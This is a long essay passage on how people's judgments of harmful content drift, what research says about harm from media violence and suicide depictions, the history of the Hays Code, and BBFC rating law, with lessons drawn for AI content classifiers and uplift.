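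Two further experiments used material closer to a moderator's work. In one, 48 students judged whether the people shown in 800 computer-generated faces were a threat. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see threats in more neutral ones. In the other, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed scientific studies, which other people had already rated from very ethical to very unethical. When the clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants started to reject ambiguous ones of a kind they had accepted earlier.

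One explanation, range–frequency theory, is that people judge an item partly by where it falls between the mildest and the strongest they have seen, and partly by how it ranks among them. In its simplest version, with equal weights,

score = ½ × (position in the range) + ½ × (share of items that are milder).

Suppose a moderator sees posts whose severity is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and removes any that score above 0.5. A post of severity 40 is 40% of the way up the range and more severe than 40% of the posts. Averaging the two gives a score of 0.40, so the post stays up. Now suppose the platform drives away most bad posters, so that only 6% of posts are above 50 and the rest are spread evenly below. The same post is still 40% of the way up the range, but it is now more severe than about 75% of posts, so it scores 0.58 and is removed.

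The theory also predicts that including more extreme posts would counter the effect. If the few remaining severe posts ran up to 200, the post would be only 20% of the way up the range and its score would fall to 0.48, just under the line. Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that Levari tested a version of this in 2022 and found that widening the range of the rare category reduced or removed the effect. A developer could try mixing known severe examples into its raters' queues.

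The effect may be less general than the first experiments suggested. According to Albrecht and Spektor, it seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which a purely statistical mechanism wouldn't predict. Visual search researchers had long known of an opposite pattern, in which people tend to miss rare targets. Feedback may explain the difference. Levari's participants judged dots without learning whether they were right, and in later experiments feedback on each dot tended to push people toward the opposite pattern. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, nominates the 2018 paper for independent replication and asks for collaborators in its notice *Prevalence-induced concept change*.

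If feedback does matter, a team that labels instructions for opening safes could get some by trying them on a safe, but film raters have no comparable test. Levari's design can't show whether a written rule protects either group, since his participants had no rulebook and no colleagues to argue with. A rule based on counting swear words should be hard to stretch, but one based on whether violence is "strong" looks about as easy to stretch as the category "blue" in his study.

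Machines may err in the other direction, by missing rare cases. Albrecht and Spektor trained a neural network to sort numbers into two categories. The categories were equally common in the first half of its training data, but in the second half 90% of the numbers came from one of them. On a similarly lopsided test set, the network recognised nearly all the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. It had a single hidden unit, so it was far simpler than a chatbot, but the reason for its failure is general. A model that minimises its total errors benefits from favouring the common category, unless its developer gives more weight to errors on the rare one. A classifier for weapon requests, which are rare, would need that correction. If it were also trained on labels from people, who may stretch the category as cases get rarer, the two biases could partly cancel or could affect different requests,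 and overall accuracy wouldn't show which.

Large language models have shown a different kind of instability by giving two labels to what is morally the same case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports how four models judged moral scenarios after slight rewording. Telling a scenario from a different perspective reversed between 21% and 27% of verdicts, and wording that pushed towards blame or excuse reversed between 9% and 12%. The tests didn't vary the mix of cases, so they don't show whether a model's threshold drifts as Levari's students' did.

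### Parents who watch one clip after another

Daniel Romer and colleagues studied repeated exposure in *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (2014). Online, 1,000 American parents of children aged 6 to 17 watched six short scenes of violence or sex from popular films, in random order. After each scene, they gave the youngest age at which they thought a child should see the film.

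For the first scene, parents set an average minimum viewing age of 16.9 for violence and 17.2 for sex. By the last scene, those ages had fallen to 13.9 and 14.0. The scenes were shown in random order, so the later ones were no milder on average. Within one sitting, parents had come to accept similar material for children about three years younger. They also became more willing to let their own child watch. The change appeared with scenes from both PG-13 and R-rated films, and parents who often watched films adjusted faster to violence.

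Romer and colleagues interpreted this as desensitisation, a weakening of the emotional response, and suggested that it might affect the industry's own raters. Comparison between clips could produce much the same numbers. A parent has nothing to compare the first clip with, and one who answers "17" can hardly go higher for a worse clip. The two explanations call for different precautions. Breaks might restore a dulled reaction, and the Motion Picture Association already spaces out repeat screenings of a film, but a rater who judges by comparison needs fixed examples to compare with.

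The experiment can't show how lenient professional raters are, because they judge whole films and discuss them. A rater who sees hundreds of films a year might keep growing more lenient or might have leveled off in the first month, and testing people on six clips in one sitting can't determine which.

This kind of drift would be an error in labels for danger. A contractor who has labelled forty sets of weapon instructions may well find the forty-first less alarming, but those instructions are as likely to work as if she had read them first. If her severity scores fall during the day, she has been scoring her own alarm rather than the danger of the instructions.

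### Whether depictions injure anyone

The experiments so far concern what people judge to be harmful or suitable. Whether depictions actually harm people is harder to study, partly because no ethics board would let researchers assign children to watch violent films for years, or show teenagers suicide scenes to see whether more of them die by suicide. Researchers mostly have to study the effects of choices that broadcasters and families have already made.

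One such case is the first season of the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, released on 31 March 2017, which follows the suicide of a teenage girl and showed her death in detail. In an analysis published in 2019, Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues used monthly American suicide figures from 2013 to 2017 to compare the months after the release with what earlier trends and seasonal patterns predicted. Among people aged 10 to 17, the rate in April 2017 was about 29% higher than expected. They estimated 195 additional deaths in that age group between April and December, and found no comparable rise among adults.

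Two findings did not fit the explanation well. The increase was mainly among boys, but the series depicts a girl's suicide, and people who imitate a suicide are thought to identify with the person who died. The rate was also already above the forecast in March, before the series was released. Bridge and colleagues pointed out that Netflix had promoted the series heavily that month, so teenagers could have seen the trailers.

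Romer reanalysed the data in 2020. He removed the national trend, which had been rising steeply for teenagers, and autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's rate to resemble the previous month's. He found that the April increase for boys was no greater than the March increase and did not persist later in the year. He concluded that monthly totals were too coarse to show that the series had done harm. Bridge and colleagues replied that he had broken the basic principles of reanalysis.

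The argument depends heavily on whether March counts as a month before exposure. If it does, something other than the series was already raising the rate, and that could explain April as well. If the trailers count as exposure, March fits Bridge's account, but that account is then hard to test, because a rise before the release fits it as well as a rise after. National death figures can't resolve this, because they don't record who had watched the series. The safest conclusion is that an effect is possible but these data don't establish it. Netflix had cut the scene in July 2019, before Romer's paper appeared. That was a reasonable precaution, since losing three minutes of film matters little compared with even a small chance of preventing deaths. But the evidence would not have met the Williams Committee's requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt for a legal prohibition.

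A rating board can learn little from that estimate about which element of a depiction matters, because it covers a whole season, its publicity and the talk around it. The estimate is even less useful for chatbots. A chatbot may spend hours answering one distressed person about that person's own situation, and there is no reason to expect the effect to be the same size or even in the same direction. A supportive answer might help someone whom a detailed answer about methods would endanger, but a single "suicide" category would include both answers.

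Research on media violence has far more data, and the two sides of the debate report similar effect sizes. Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 studies in 2018 that had followed more than 17,000 young people over time. They found that playing violent video games predicted later physical aggression, with a standardised effect of about 0.08 after adjusting for earlier aggression and other factors the studies had measured. Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson combined 28 such studies in 2020, with about 21,000 young people, and found a correlation of about 0.06. A correlation of that size accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in aggression between people.

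The two teams disagreed about what such a small effect means. Drummond's team thought it was too small to matter in practice and that flaws in the questionnaires could have produced it. Prescott's team thought the evidence that games increase aggression was strong enough to answer the sceptics. A tiny average effect can matter if millions of children play, but only if it is real. Studies that follow children over time can't rule out every other difference between those who choose violent games and those who don't. Many of these studies also count fights and threats reported by the children themselves, which are much more common than the serious assaults most people have in mind when they worry about violent media.

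This evidence gives little support for calling simulated violence "dangerous", so a board that restricts it does better to rely on what upsets children or what their parents want. Even this conclusion applies only loosely to film, because film viewers watch violence rather than carrying it out themselves as game players do.

The research is also of little use for judging uplift. Studies of media violence test whether a depiction makes people more inclined to hurt someone, whereas the worry about weapon instructions is that they make people who already want to hurt someone more able to do so. Even a meta-analysis that found violent entertainment had no effect would give no reassurance about a tested weapon recipe. To measure uplift, a researcher would have to give volunteers a harmless task about as difficult as making a weapon, let some use the AI system and others only a search engine, and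 compare how far each group got.

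## What the Hays Code put in one list

Hollywood's 1930 Production Code separated the concern that a film might make people want to commit a crime from the concern that it might show them how. It also included a long list of things its writers considered bad taste. Whether these distinctions survived depended on how the industry enforced and amended the Code over the next 38 years.

### From a list of cuts to a seal of approval

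The Code grew out of a 1927 list that the industry called the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls". A committee under the MGM producer Irving Thalberg compiled it from the restrictions that American state boards and foreign censors had been imposing on films, according to Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*. The list banned 11 subjects and required special care with 26 more.

Read as levels of danger, these two tiers are nearly upside down. The forbidden tier included swearing, nudity, childbirth, venereal disease and ridicule of the clergy, and its only serious crimes were drug trafficking and forced prostitution. Arson, safe-cracking, smuggling and techniques of murder were in the milder tier. Even there, the stated purpose of taking care was to eliminate "vulgarity and suggestiveness" and emphasise good taste. Only the entry on theft, safe-cracking and dynamite mentioned a consequence,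 in a bracketed warning about the effect of too much detail "upon the moron". (Maltby notes that this word was a common indirect term for the immigrant working class.) The tiers probably make more sense as a forecast of what censors would cut, since a burglary might get through but a scene of childbirth had little chance of surviving.

Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher of film trade papers, wanted a code based on moral principles and recruited a Jesuit priest, Daniel Lord, to write it. Thalberg submitted a rival draft, in which he argued that people exaggerated the moral influence of films and that a commercial film existed only to entertain. In March 1930 the studios' association published a version that began with three of Lord's general principles, including that no film should "lower the moral standards of those who see it". A list of "particular applications" followed, which mostly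 elaborated the 1927 list. The association left Lord's longer explanation, the "Reasons", out of that first publication. Maltby points out that the Code contained no explanation of how the principles related to the list.

For four years, a studio that disliked the association's advice could appeal to a jury of production heads from the other studios. In June 1934, under the threat of a Catholic boycott, the association abolished the jury and set up the Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, a Catholic layman who had secretly helped organise the campaign. The association's members agreed not to release any film without the new office's seal. Maltby called the $25,000 fine for breaking this rule "no more than window dressing". Nobody ever tried to collect it, and doing so would probably have breached antitrust law.

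### The grounds the drafters gave

Hayes (2009) sets out the successive versions of the Hays Code, together with the Reasons, in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*. On crime, the Reasons give three grounds for restraint. A film must not teach methods of crime, inspire potential criminals to imitate it, or make criminals "seem heroic and justified". Other sections rest on taste, and most clauses fit under one of these four grounds.

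| Ground | Clauses resting on it | What the viewer supposedly does |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods of crime | No detailed methods of theft, safe-cracking, arson, smuggling or blowing up trains | Learns how to commit the crime |
| Inspiring imitation | No murder technique that invites copying | Wants to commit it |
| Winning sympathy for wrongdoing | No justified revenge, attractive adultery or unjust court system | Comes to think wrongdoing acceptable |
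| Bad taste | Care with vulgarity, bedrooms, hangings, surgical operations and branding | Feels disgusted or embarrassed |

From the start, the Code's clause on vulgarity covered "low, disgusting, unpleasant, though not necessarily evil, subjects", so the drafters knew that something could be disgusting without being evil. Their distinction is close to the one between offensiveness and danger, but not identical, because Lord counted adultery between consenting adults as evil, and that need not put anyone at risk of injury.

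The Reasons also suggest that disgust can protect an audience. They separate sins that repel people, such as murder, cruelty and most theft, from sins that attract them, such as daring robberies and "sex sins". Films could treat the repellent ones with less care because viewers would condemn them instinctively. If that is right, a rater who objects most to whatever revolts her is worrying about the wrong scenes. The Reasons add that people might get used even to murder if they saw it too often, much as Romer and colleagues later suggested that parents' reactions weaken from one clip to the next.

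The Reasons offer no evidence for any of this and call the effect of indecent books and "unclean art" on people's lives "obvious". Critics of the industry sponsored the Payne Fund Studies, twelve investigations by psychologists and sociologists that appeared soon afterwards. According to Maltby's summary, the studies found that films could arouse emotions and influence attitudes, but that the effects depended on viewers' age and social situation, and that films mainly reinforced values people already held. This didn't satisfy the sponsors, whose publicity emphasised the findings closest to what they had expected.

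The Code gives no grounds for some clauses. The Reasons describe vulgarity, obscenity and profanity as hardly needing explanation, and do not cover the ban on "miscegenation", which the Code defined as a sexual relationship between the white and black races. Anyone applying the four-question test to that ban could not answer the first question, because the Code names nobody such a film would injure.

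### One seal for every objection

Breen's office could explain its objections separately, and in its letters it often did. In August 1939 he wrote to the head of Columbia Pictures about the script that became *His Girl Friday*, a comedy about newspaper reporters. Maltby describes the objections:

- The British censors would refuse any film with a character who was even suggestively insane.
- States and countries without the death penalty would probably cut a gallows scene, so the studio should shoot an alternative.
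- Government censors were likely to delete talk of "doing away with the profit system".
- Breen himself wanted the word "lousy" removed, along with any suggestion that one character was a prostitute.
- In a separate letter, he warned that the story might offend newspapermen.

Five days later Breen met the producer and director, who agreed to portray the insane man as "a confused soul" and drop the drunken reporters. Of the five items, only the fourth was a ruling under the Code. The others were forecasts or public relations, and none concerned a method of crime.

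The office could object to a film on many grounds, but its only formal power was to refuse a seal to the finished film. Its comments on scripts were advisory. In principle, a film with "lousy" in the dialogue faced the same penalty as a film with a workable method of arson. Over time, Breen also made fewer distinctions in his letters between the Code, what other censors would probably do, and "industry policy", the association's term for avoiding offence to powerful interests. In 1938, when the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the studios, Francis Harmon conducted an internal investigation and urged the office to take "very great care" to separate rulings that carried a penalty from advice that didn't.

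As of November 1939, the association's Code listed about 35 words, sounds and kinds of joke under "Profanity", and the office could not approve any of them. They included irreverent uses of "God", several insults for women and for gay men, the rude noise known as a Bronx cheer, jokes about travelling salesmen, and "lousy". The list also included "fire, cries of", alphabetically between a vulgar use of "finger" and "Gawd". The association probably banned it because people in a crowded cinema might take the cry for a real alarm and crush one another on the way out, a danger that does not depend on anyone finding the word offensive.

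A second list gave words that government censors always deleted. The specific names of poisons, which American boards cut, appear between "gigolo" and "punk", two words the British objected to. Someone planning a murder might learn something from the name of a poison, though probably little they couldn't have found in a library. The list doesn't distinguish this worry from the objection to "gigolo".

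The third list consisted of ten slurs for ethnic and national groups, and its wording was weaker. The office must not approve "lousy", but film-makers "should" omit the slurs because they offended customers, particularly abroad. In a later printing of the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *A Code to Govern the Making of Motion and Talking Pictures* (1934), with a foreword dated December 1944, the wording was weaker still, and the office "may take cognizance" of the offence the slurs gave. That printing omitted the list with the poisons but kept "lousy" and the cries of fire.

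In 1956 the association moved nine of the ten slurs out of the profanity section and put them beside a new rule against films that tended to "incite bigotry or hatred" between peoples. They belonged there more, because a slur might turn the audience against a group of people whether or not anyone in the cinema took offence. Even then, film-makers only had to avoid such words where they could, since the wording for slurs was "should be avoided", while the wording for vulgar expressions was "are forbidden".

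### Which rules tightened and which relaxed

Hayes dates the amendments, and they don't all run in one direction.

| Subject | Rule in 1930 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | No explicit methods | Tightened in 1938: no details of crime, as few killings as possible, no machine guns in criminals' hands, no police officers killed by criminals. Relaxed in 1951: officers could die if the plot absolutely required it |
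| Drugs | Never show the illegal trade | Relaxed in 1946, tightened back to a total ban in 1951, relaxed under six conditions in 1956 |
| Interracial relationships | Forbidden | Relaxed in 1956: clause dropped |
| "Sex perversion", which in practice meant homosexuality | Forbidden, even by inference | Relaxed in 1961: "restraint and care" |
| Brutality | Keep within good taste | Tightened in 1956: no excessive cruelty and no detailed, prolonged violence or torture |

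One of the 1938 rules on crime comes close to the idea of uplift. It forbade "new, unique or trick methods" of concealing guns, so a film could presumably show a gun in a coat pocket, which every criminal already knew about. The 1930 clause on safe-cracking had no such limit and covered any detailed method, even a familiar one. But the 1938 rules also banned the off-screen sound of a gangster's machine gun, which could not teach anyone how to commit a crime. The stated reason for limiting killings was that frequent murders on screen would "lessen regard for the sacredness of life", a claim about attitudes that the Code's writers could not check.

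The drug rule is harder to defend as a response to danger. Within ten years the association lifted a total ban, restored it and lifted it again, and the text contains no discovery about drugs or audiences that might explain either reversal. The 1956 version was still the most carefully drafted rule in the Code. It barred films from showing how to obtain or take drugs, stressing their pleasant effects, emphasising the profits of the trade, or suggesting that addicts could give up quickly and easily. Each condition covers a way a film could lead somebody into trouble. A scene in which an addict recovers over a weekend would offend hardly anyone, but it might mislead a viewer who was thinking of trying heroin.

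The Code gave no comparable reason for its rules on interracial relationships and homosexuality. Apart from the general fear for the audience's moral standards, it never said who would suffer if a film broke them. So the association could remove the first rule in 1956 and loosen the second in 1961 without risking anyone's safety. By doing so, it admitted that fewer people objected to these subjects, or that their objections counted for less.

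### What "uniform interpretation" meant

The Code came with a "Resolution for Uniform Interpretation", which set out a procedure for applying it uniformly but defined no terms. After 1934, one office read the scripts and watched every finished film before the laboratory made prints. The office had to state in writing where a film broke the Code, and a studio could appeal only to the association's board of directors. The office also decided how much kissing was "excessive". *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of the system in the 1950s, reports that Breen said "I am the Code!" when he told a new employee to listen to him and not waste time reading it.

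An office run like that may have been fairly consistent while he ran it. *Hollywood's Production Code*, a 1940 magazine reprint of the text, reports that the office wrote 26,808 opinions between 1934 and 1938, or about 15 a day. In 1936 the office bound some of its decisions into volumes and sent them to legislators as proof that self-regulation worked, but liberal critics then cited them as proof of political censorship. Neither the volumes nor the total can show whether two officers would have raised the same objections to the same script.

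Bargaining made matters worse. Maltby describes writers who left in lines they expected to lose, hoping to trade them for something else, and he reads Breen's fiercest rejections as opening bids. A finished film therefore depended partly on how well its producer negotiated. The words "thoroughly and completely unacceptable" in the file might mean that the office found a story dangerous, or that it wanted a few changes and was asking for more than it expected to get.

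The Code's administrators first rejected *Tea and Sympathy* and then approved it, though the text of the Code had not changed. In the stage play, schoolboys torment a boy they suspect of being gay, and the housemaster's wife sleeps with him to restore his confidence. Breen's deputies saw it in New York in 1953 and told one studio after another that they could find no way to film it under the Code. Geoffrey Shurlock, who took over from Breen in 1954, still said in March 1955 that the story broke the rules on homosexuality and adultery, but he approved it that August. The studio had agreed to cuts and later added a letter in which the wife calls the affair wrong, but the suspicion about the boy remained central to the plot. *Censorship and Self-Regulation* reports one historian's guess that Shurlock compromised because other distributors were starting to release films without a seal.

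The best-known exception concerned nudity. Under the Code, complete nudity was "never permitted", and according to the Reasons, the needs of a plot could never justify it. *The Pawnbroker* (1964), Sidney Lumet's film about a Holocaust survivor, contained two scenes with bare breasts, and the office refused it a seal. On appeal, the association voted 6 to 3 to grant one if the producers shortened the scenes, calling the film a "special and unique case". This was a sensible judgment about a serious film, but it relied on the argument from context that the Reasons had ruled out, and the association gave other producers no test for whether their films would qualify.

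### "National feelings" and anti-Nazi films

Another clause required film-makers to fairly represent the "history, institutions, prominent people and citizenry of all nations". It reads like a rule against crude stereotypes, but in the late 1930s it also became a reason to soften how films portrayed Nazi Germany.

In *Regulating the Screen*, Koppes describes how Breen applied the principle that no nationality should appear uniformly evil, so films with bad Nazis also needed good Germans. When a 1941 script for *Man Hunt* made all its Nazis brutal and all its British characters sympathetic, he demanded that Twentieth Century-Fox tone it down before he would issue a seal. Some of his staff had called an earlier film, *Confessions of a Nazi Spy* (1939), unfair because it ignored Hitler's "unchallenged political and social achievements". Warner Bros. won approval for that film largely because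 it was based on testimony from a real spy trial in New York. Koppes concludes that without Breen and Hays, Hollywood would have opposed the Axis powers more strongly and more often. He also quotes private letters in which Breen called Jews "the scum of the scum of the earth".

Historians disagree about how much the clause, or even the office, had to do with Hollywood's caution. Koppes himself says that the Code didn't prohibit politics and that Hays often relied on "industry policy" instead. Maltby stresses trade, saying that MGM paid $200,000 for the screen rights to *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's novel about an American dictatorship, but dropped the project in 1936 because the industry couldn't risk angering foreign governments. According to the Norman Lear Center, Breen also argued that films attacking anti-Semitism might awaken prejudice and make things worse for Jews.

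The sharpest quarrel began in 2013, when Ben Urwand's *The Collaboration* accused the studios of making a pact with Hitler out of greed. Thomas Doherty, who had just published his own book on Hollywood and the Nazis, called the charge slanderous. In *Thomas Doherty and the Debate over Hollywood and Hitler* (Columbia University Press, 2013), he praises Urwand's archival work but distrusts history that lets the present feel "smugly superior to the past". Jerome Christensen, who reviewed the dispute in *competition over collaboration* (Los Angeles Review of Books), mostly sides with Doherty. He points out that several studios had left Germany by mid-1934, and that the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish organisation, had itself opposed one anti-Nazi script for fear of a backlash in America. But the script's owner testified that Louis B. Mayer, the head of MGM, had told him the film would never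 be made because "we have terrific income in Germany".

Christensen also notices a parallel that Urwand missed between the Code's clause and a German law of 1932. The law allowed officials to refuse import permits to any producer who distributed films damaging to German prestige anywhere in the world. Christensen suggests that the clause may have made the association more willing to accept the law, since it could tell itself that the two rules were much the same.

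Greed, fear and prejudice probably all played a part, and the balance differed between studios. Whatever the motives, the clause was flawed because it protected national feelings whether or not the offended party had a good reason to be offended. Simester and von Hirsch thought Feinberg should have asked whether such a reason existed. In practice, the office therefore had to attend to whoever could complain most effectively. Germany's consul in Los Angeles demanded cuts and could get a studio's films barred from the German market, while the Jews his government was persecuting had no such power over a studio's sales.

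### One censor in place of many

The best defence of the Code is that the alternative was worse. According to Hayes (2008), in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1968)*, the studio owners wanted to prevent a national government censor and leave state and local boards with nothing to cut. Maltby reports that more than 60% of the studios' domestic sales, and nearly all their foreign ones, came from places with government censorship. Sound had also made local cuts destructive, because removing film from early sound prints put them out of sync.

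The state boards did conflict. In 1953 Breen's office refused a seal to *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy whose characters often talk about virginity but don't have sex. Three state boards banned the film and four approved it, so two of those seven boards picked at random would have agreed only 43% of the time. The film was unusually controversial, so this figure doesn't show how often the boards usually agreed, but a producer facing seven such verdicts had some reason to prefer a single verdict.

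The Code gave studios only partial protection from censor boards. By Maltby's account, it reduced the boards' cuts by between 30% and 50% in its early years. The association also prevented the spread of state censorship after 1922, but it never got rid of the existing boards, so its own office became an extra layer on top of them. A single censor who has to satisfy all the others tends to adopt all their objections. If seven boards each objected to 10% of scenes, independently of one another, at least one board would object to 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, of scenes. Real boards' objections would overlap a good deal, which lowers the figure, but it can't fall below the share that the strictest board rejects. Maltby says that Hollywood showed married couples sleeping in single beds, even to American audiences, because the British censors required it.

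This defence also lost force as the censors did. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled in *Burstyn v. Wilson* that constitutional free speech protection covered films, and over the next few years American courts struck down a series of vague censorship standards. By 1965 only four state boards and ten local ones were still active. Meanwhile, *The Moon Is Blue* had become a hit without a seal, and other producers had noticed. The association cut the Code down to a short list of points in 1966. Two years later its president, Jack Valenti, announced the age ratings that replaced the Code, which had already lost much of its power by then, according to *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*.

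## How the British and American film boards decide ratings today

The British and American boards use different principles to decide what counts against a film and how much. The British board, the BBFC, considers whether a film would offend people and whether it might harm them, and the law requires it to consider harm. The Motion Picture Association's board tries to predict the rating that most American parents would choose.

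### Offence and harm in the British guidelines

The BBFC's current Classification Guidelines came into force on 1 May 2024. According to the BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines. Shaped by you*, the board consulted a record 12,000 people in 2023 before revising them. The research company We Are Family ran the consultation, as the magazine article *Ratings Rumbles* (2024) reports.

The Guidelines define harm widely, to include viewers going on to hurt themselves or somebody else, but also moral harm to the viewer and harm to society. The BBFC's *The Human Centipede Series*, a case study of three horror films, gives some examples: encouraging a dehumanised view of other people, callousness towards victims, and pleasure in their pain and humiliation. A viewer could acquire all these attitudes and never injure anyone. Samuel Silkin made a similar allowance for "pollution of the mind" in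 the Commons debate on the Williams report. Both have the same drawback, which is that someone who strongly dislikes a film can nearly always describe its effect on viewers in those terms.

Under the Guidelines, the board relies on its own expertise and on public opinion when research on harm is inconclusive, which it usually is. Public opinion is what the board wants to measure when it rates swearing, but when it judges harm, it uses public opinion to fill a gap in the evidence. However, 12,000 members of the public can't know more about the effects of films than the researchers who have failed to agree on them.

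Two headings in the Guidelines show the difference most clearly. Under "language", the board judges how much offence the words are likely to cause. Under "dangerous behaviour", it considers how easily viewers could imitate what they see and whether the scene gives them "novel information". Suppose a burglar in one film swears for a minute while failing to open a safe, and a burglar in another silently opens one by a method that works. The first film's rating might rise because the swearing is likely to offend, and the second's because viewers could learn the method, even if nobody minded watching it.

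Novel information is close to what AI developers call uplift. *BBFC Classification*, a page on the anti-censorship website Melon Farmers, reprints the BBFC's January 2006 answer to a question about criminal techniques in the film *The Mechanic*. The board said it might cut a technique that contained "genuinely useful information", meaning something that viewers couldn't easily work out for themselves. But it no longer tended to cut lock-picking or hot-wiring, because the police had told it that films usually leave out crucial details, that the methods often don't work on modern locks, and that the easiest way to break into a car is to smash the window.

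The point about the window is a judgment of uplift, because even a complete and accurate lesson in picking a car's lock adds little for a thief who can break the window. The board also took advice from people who deal with car thieves, which is a better check on danger than another examiner's opinion. But the point about missing details doesn't apply to chatbots, because a user can ask for the missing step.

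A method's novelty also doesn't always match the uplift it provides. A method may be new to most viewers and still be useless, while a fourteen-year-old may not know one that is in every public library. A film board can keep the film from fourteen-year-olds by rating it 18, but an AI developer often doesn't know for certain how old a user is.

Some of the board's other headings mix offence and danger. The BBFC's guide to violence says that scenes dwelling on a victim's suffering may get a higher rating because they are distressing to watch. The board also considers whether viewers might easily copy the violent techniques shown. Two films could therefore get the same rating for violence, one because it upsets viewers and the other because it shows them a technique they could copy.

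### The harm test in British law

The BBFC considers harm partly because the law requires it to. According to the BBFC's *The Video Recordings Act*, Parliament made ratings compulsory for videos in 1984, after an outcry over unclassified horror tapes. Ten years later it added a harm test, in response to public worry about screen violence after the murder of the toddler James Bulger. *Part VII Obscenity and Pornography and Videos*, the section of the 1994 law containing the test, requires the board to have "special regard (among the other relevant factors)" to any harm that a video may cause to its likely viewers or, through their behaviour, to society. The harm must come from the way the video deals with crime, illegal drugs, violence, horror or sex. Swearing isn't on this list, so the board has to rely on another factor, such as what the public will accept, to give a video a 15 for its language.

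A dispute over pornography soon raised the question of how much evidence of harm the board needs. R18 is the BBFC's most restrictive category, for explicit videos that only licensed sex shops may sell. The board had refused to classify seven such videos unless the distributors removed the most explicit shots. It worried mainly that children might find the tapes at home. The distributors appealed to the independent Video Appeals Committee. The five members who heard the case included two novelists and a former professor of child psychiatry, and they ruled for the distributors by four to one. The BBFC then asked a judge to overturn the ruling.

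In the High Court case *R v Video Appeals Committee of British Board of Film Classification* (2000), both sides accepted that some children would see the videos and that some of those children might be harmed. They disagreed about how to treat a risk that nobody could measure. The BBFC argued that it should refuse a certificate until someone had measured the risk and shown it to be acceptable. David Pannick, for one of the distributors, replied that this would be strange, because the board could pass a video with a known risk if other factors outweighed it but would have to refuse one whose risk was only speculative.

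The evidence was thin on both sides. The BBFC relied on a consultant child psychiatrist with 22 years' experience, who had "not the slightest doubt" that some children would suffer serious trauma and described one case from her practice. Its lawyers also said that about half of the 10,000 copies of each video would go to homes with children. The panel noted that other health experts had not complained and that there was no systematic research. It concluded that the risk to children was "on present evidence, insignificant". Mr Justice Hooper found some inconsistencies in the panel's reasoning but let the decision stand. He thought the BBFC's caution might be perfectly reasonable, but that the law did not require everyone to share it.

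The history of the R18 category weakened the board's case. According to *New Labour versus Horny Catbabe*, a journal article critical of the government, a Home Office minister asked the BBFC's director in June 1996 to relax the R18 rules, because the police were worried about the black market in pornography. The board began passing more explicit videos in February 1997. By November it had gone back to its old rules, because police and customs officers feared that courts would find the new videos obscene. It became more permissive again late in 1998 after losing an appeal, until a new director, Robin Duval, ended this in January 1999. The board had therefore changed its standard four times in two years, each time because of crime, obscenity law or its own published rules. In a statement to the panel, Duval conceded that there was no research on the risk to under-age viewers.

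Hansard (2000) records the government's concern about the judgment, but eight years later another judge gave the BBFC more leeway. The board had refused to classify *Manhunt 2*, a video game full of killing, and the appeals panel had overruled it because it thought the game was unlikely to cause actual harm. 5RB's *R (on the application of British Board of Film Classification) v Video Appeals Committee* (2008), a barristers' summary of the case, explains why the judge sent it back. Parliament had written of harm that "may be" caused, so nobody had to prove that the game had harmed or would harm anyone. The panel was also wrong to look for a "devastating" effect, a word it had taken from a minister's speech.

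Together, the two judgments allow the BBFC to refuse a work because of harm that nobody has demonstrated, but don't oblige it to do so whenever harm is possible. This requires far less evidence than the Williams Committee's standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and leaves most of the decision to the discretion of whoever weighs the risk.

Another part of the *Video Recordings Act 1984* lists offensive and dangerous material together. Educational videos and videos about sport, music or religion don't normally need a rating, but they lose this exemption if they contain any of 15 kinds of material. These include "techniques likely to be useful in the commission of offences", swearing, and words likely to cause offence on grounds such as race or disability. The mixture does little damage here, because any item on the list only means that the distributor has to send the video to the BBFC.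 Its staff watch the video and can then consider swearing and criminal techniques separately. An AI developer could reasonably use a mixed list in the same way, to select messages for a closer look, but it would be a mistake to refuse everything on the list.

### Chainsticks and *The Human Centipede*

From 1979 into the 1990s, the BBFC tried to prevent imitation by keeping chainsticks, or nunchaku (two short sticks joined by a chain), off the screen. Bruce Lee's martial-arts film *Enter the Dragon* had been out in Britain for five years when the press began to worry about London youths carrying the weapon. The BBFC's *Enter the Dragon* describes how the board's director, James Ferman, recalled the film in December 1979 to re-examine it. According to the University of Westminster's *Enter The Dragon*, the board asked the distributor to remove every sight of the weapon from the film, the trailer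 and the posters.

Even a rule about an object can be hard to apply consistently. The BBFC's *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles II* recounts that examiners had trouble telling whether a turtle was swinging chainsticks or a string of sausages. The distributor assured them it was sausages, and one examiner warned that cutting sausages for resembling a weapon might be unwise. The Los Angeles Times' *Movies* (1993) reports that Rob Cohen, who directed a film about Bruce Lee's life, called the board's objection to his fight scenes "completely racist".

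The board was following public worry more than injuries, although the policy was ostensibly about danger. During the 1990s, as fears about chainsticks faded and fears about knives grew, the board stopped treating martial-arts weapons differently from other weapons and began to consider how a film presented a weapon. Most kitchens already had knives in 1979, so if ease of imitation was the test, knives should have worried the board more than chainsticks did then.

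The board separated offence from harm more clearly in its decisions on Tom Six's three *Human Centipede* films. In the first, a surgeon sews three captives together, mouth to anus. The BBFC (2011) called the idea "undoubtedly tasteless and disgusting", but had passed the film uncut at 18. In June 2011 it refused to classify the sequel, which made the DVD illegal to supply anywhere in the United Kingdom. The sequel's main character becomes sexually obsessed with a recording of the first film and acts it out on victims of his own. The board objected that the film linked sexual arousal with torture and rape and invited viewers to share the man's pleasure. It found "a real, as opposed to a fanciful, risk" of harm to viewers. Four years later it passed the third film uncut. It accepted that the film might shock and offend people, but thought its comic tone and unerotic treatment of sexual violence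 removed any credible risk of harm.

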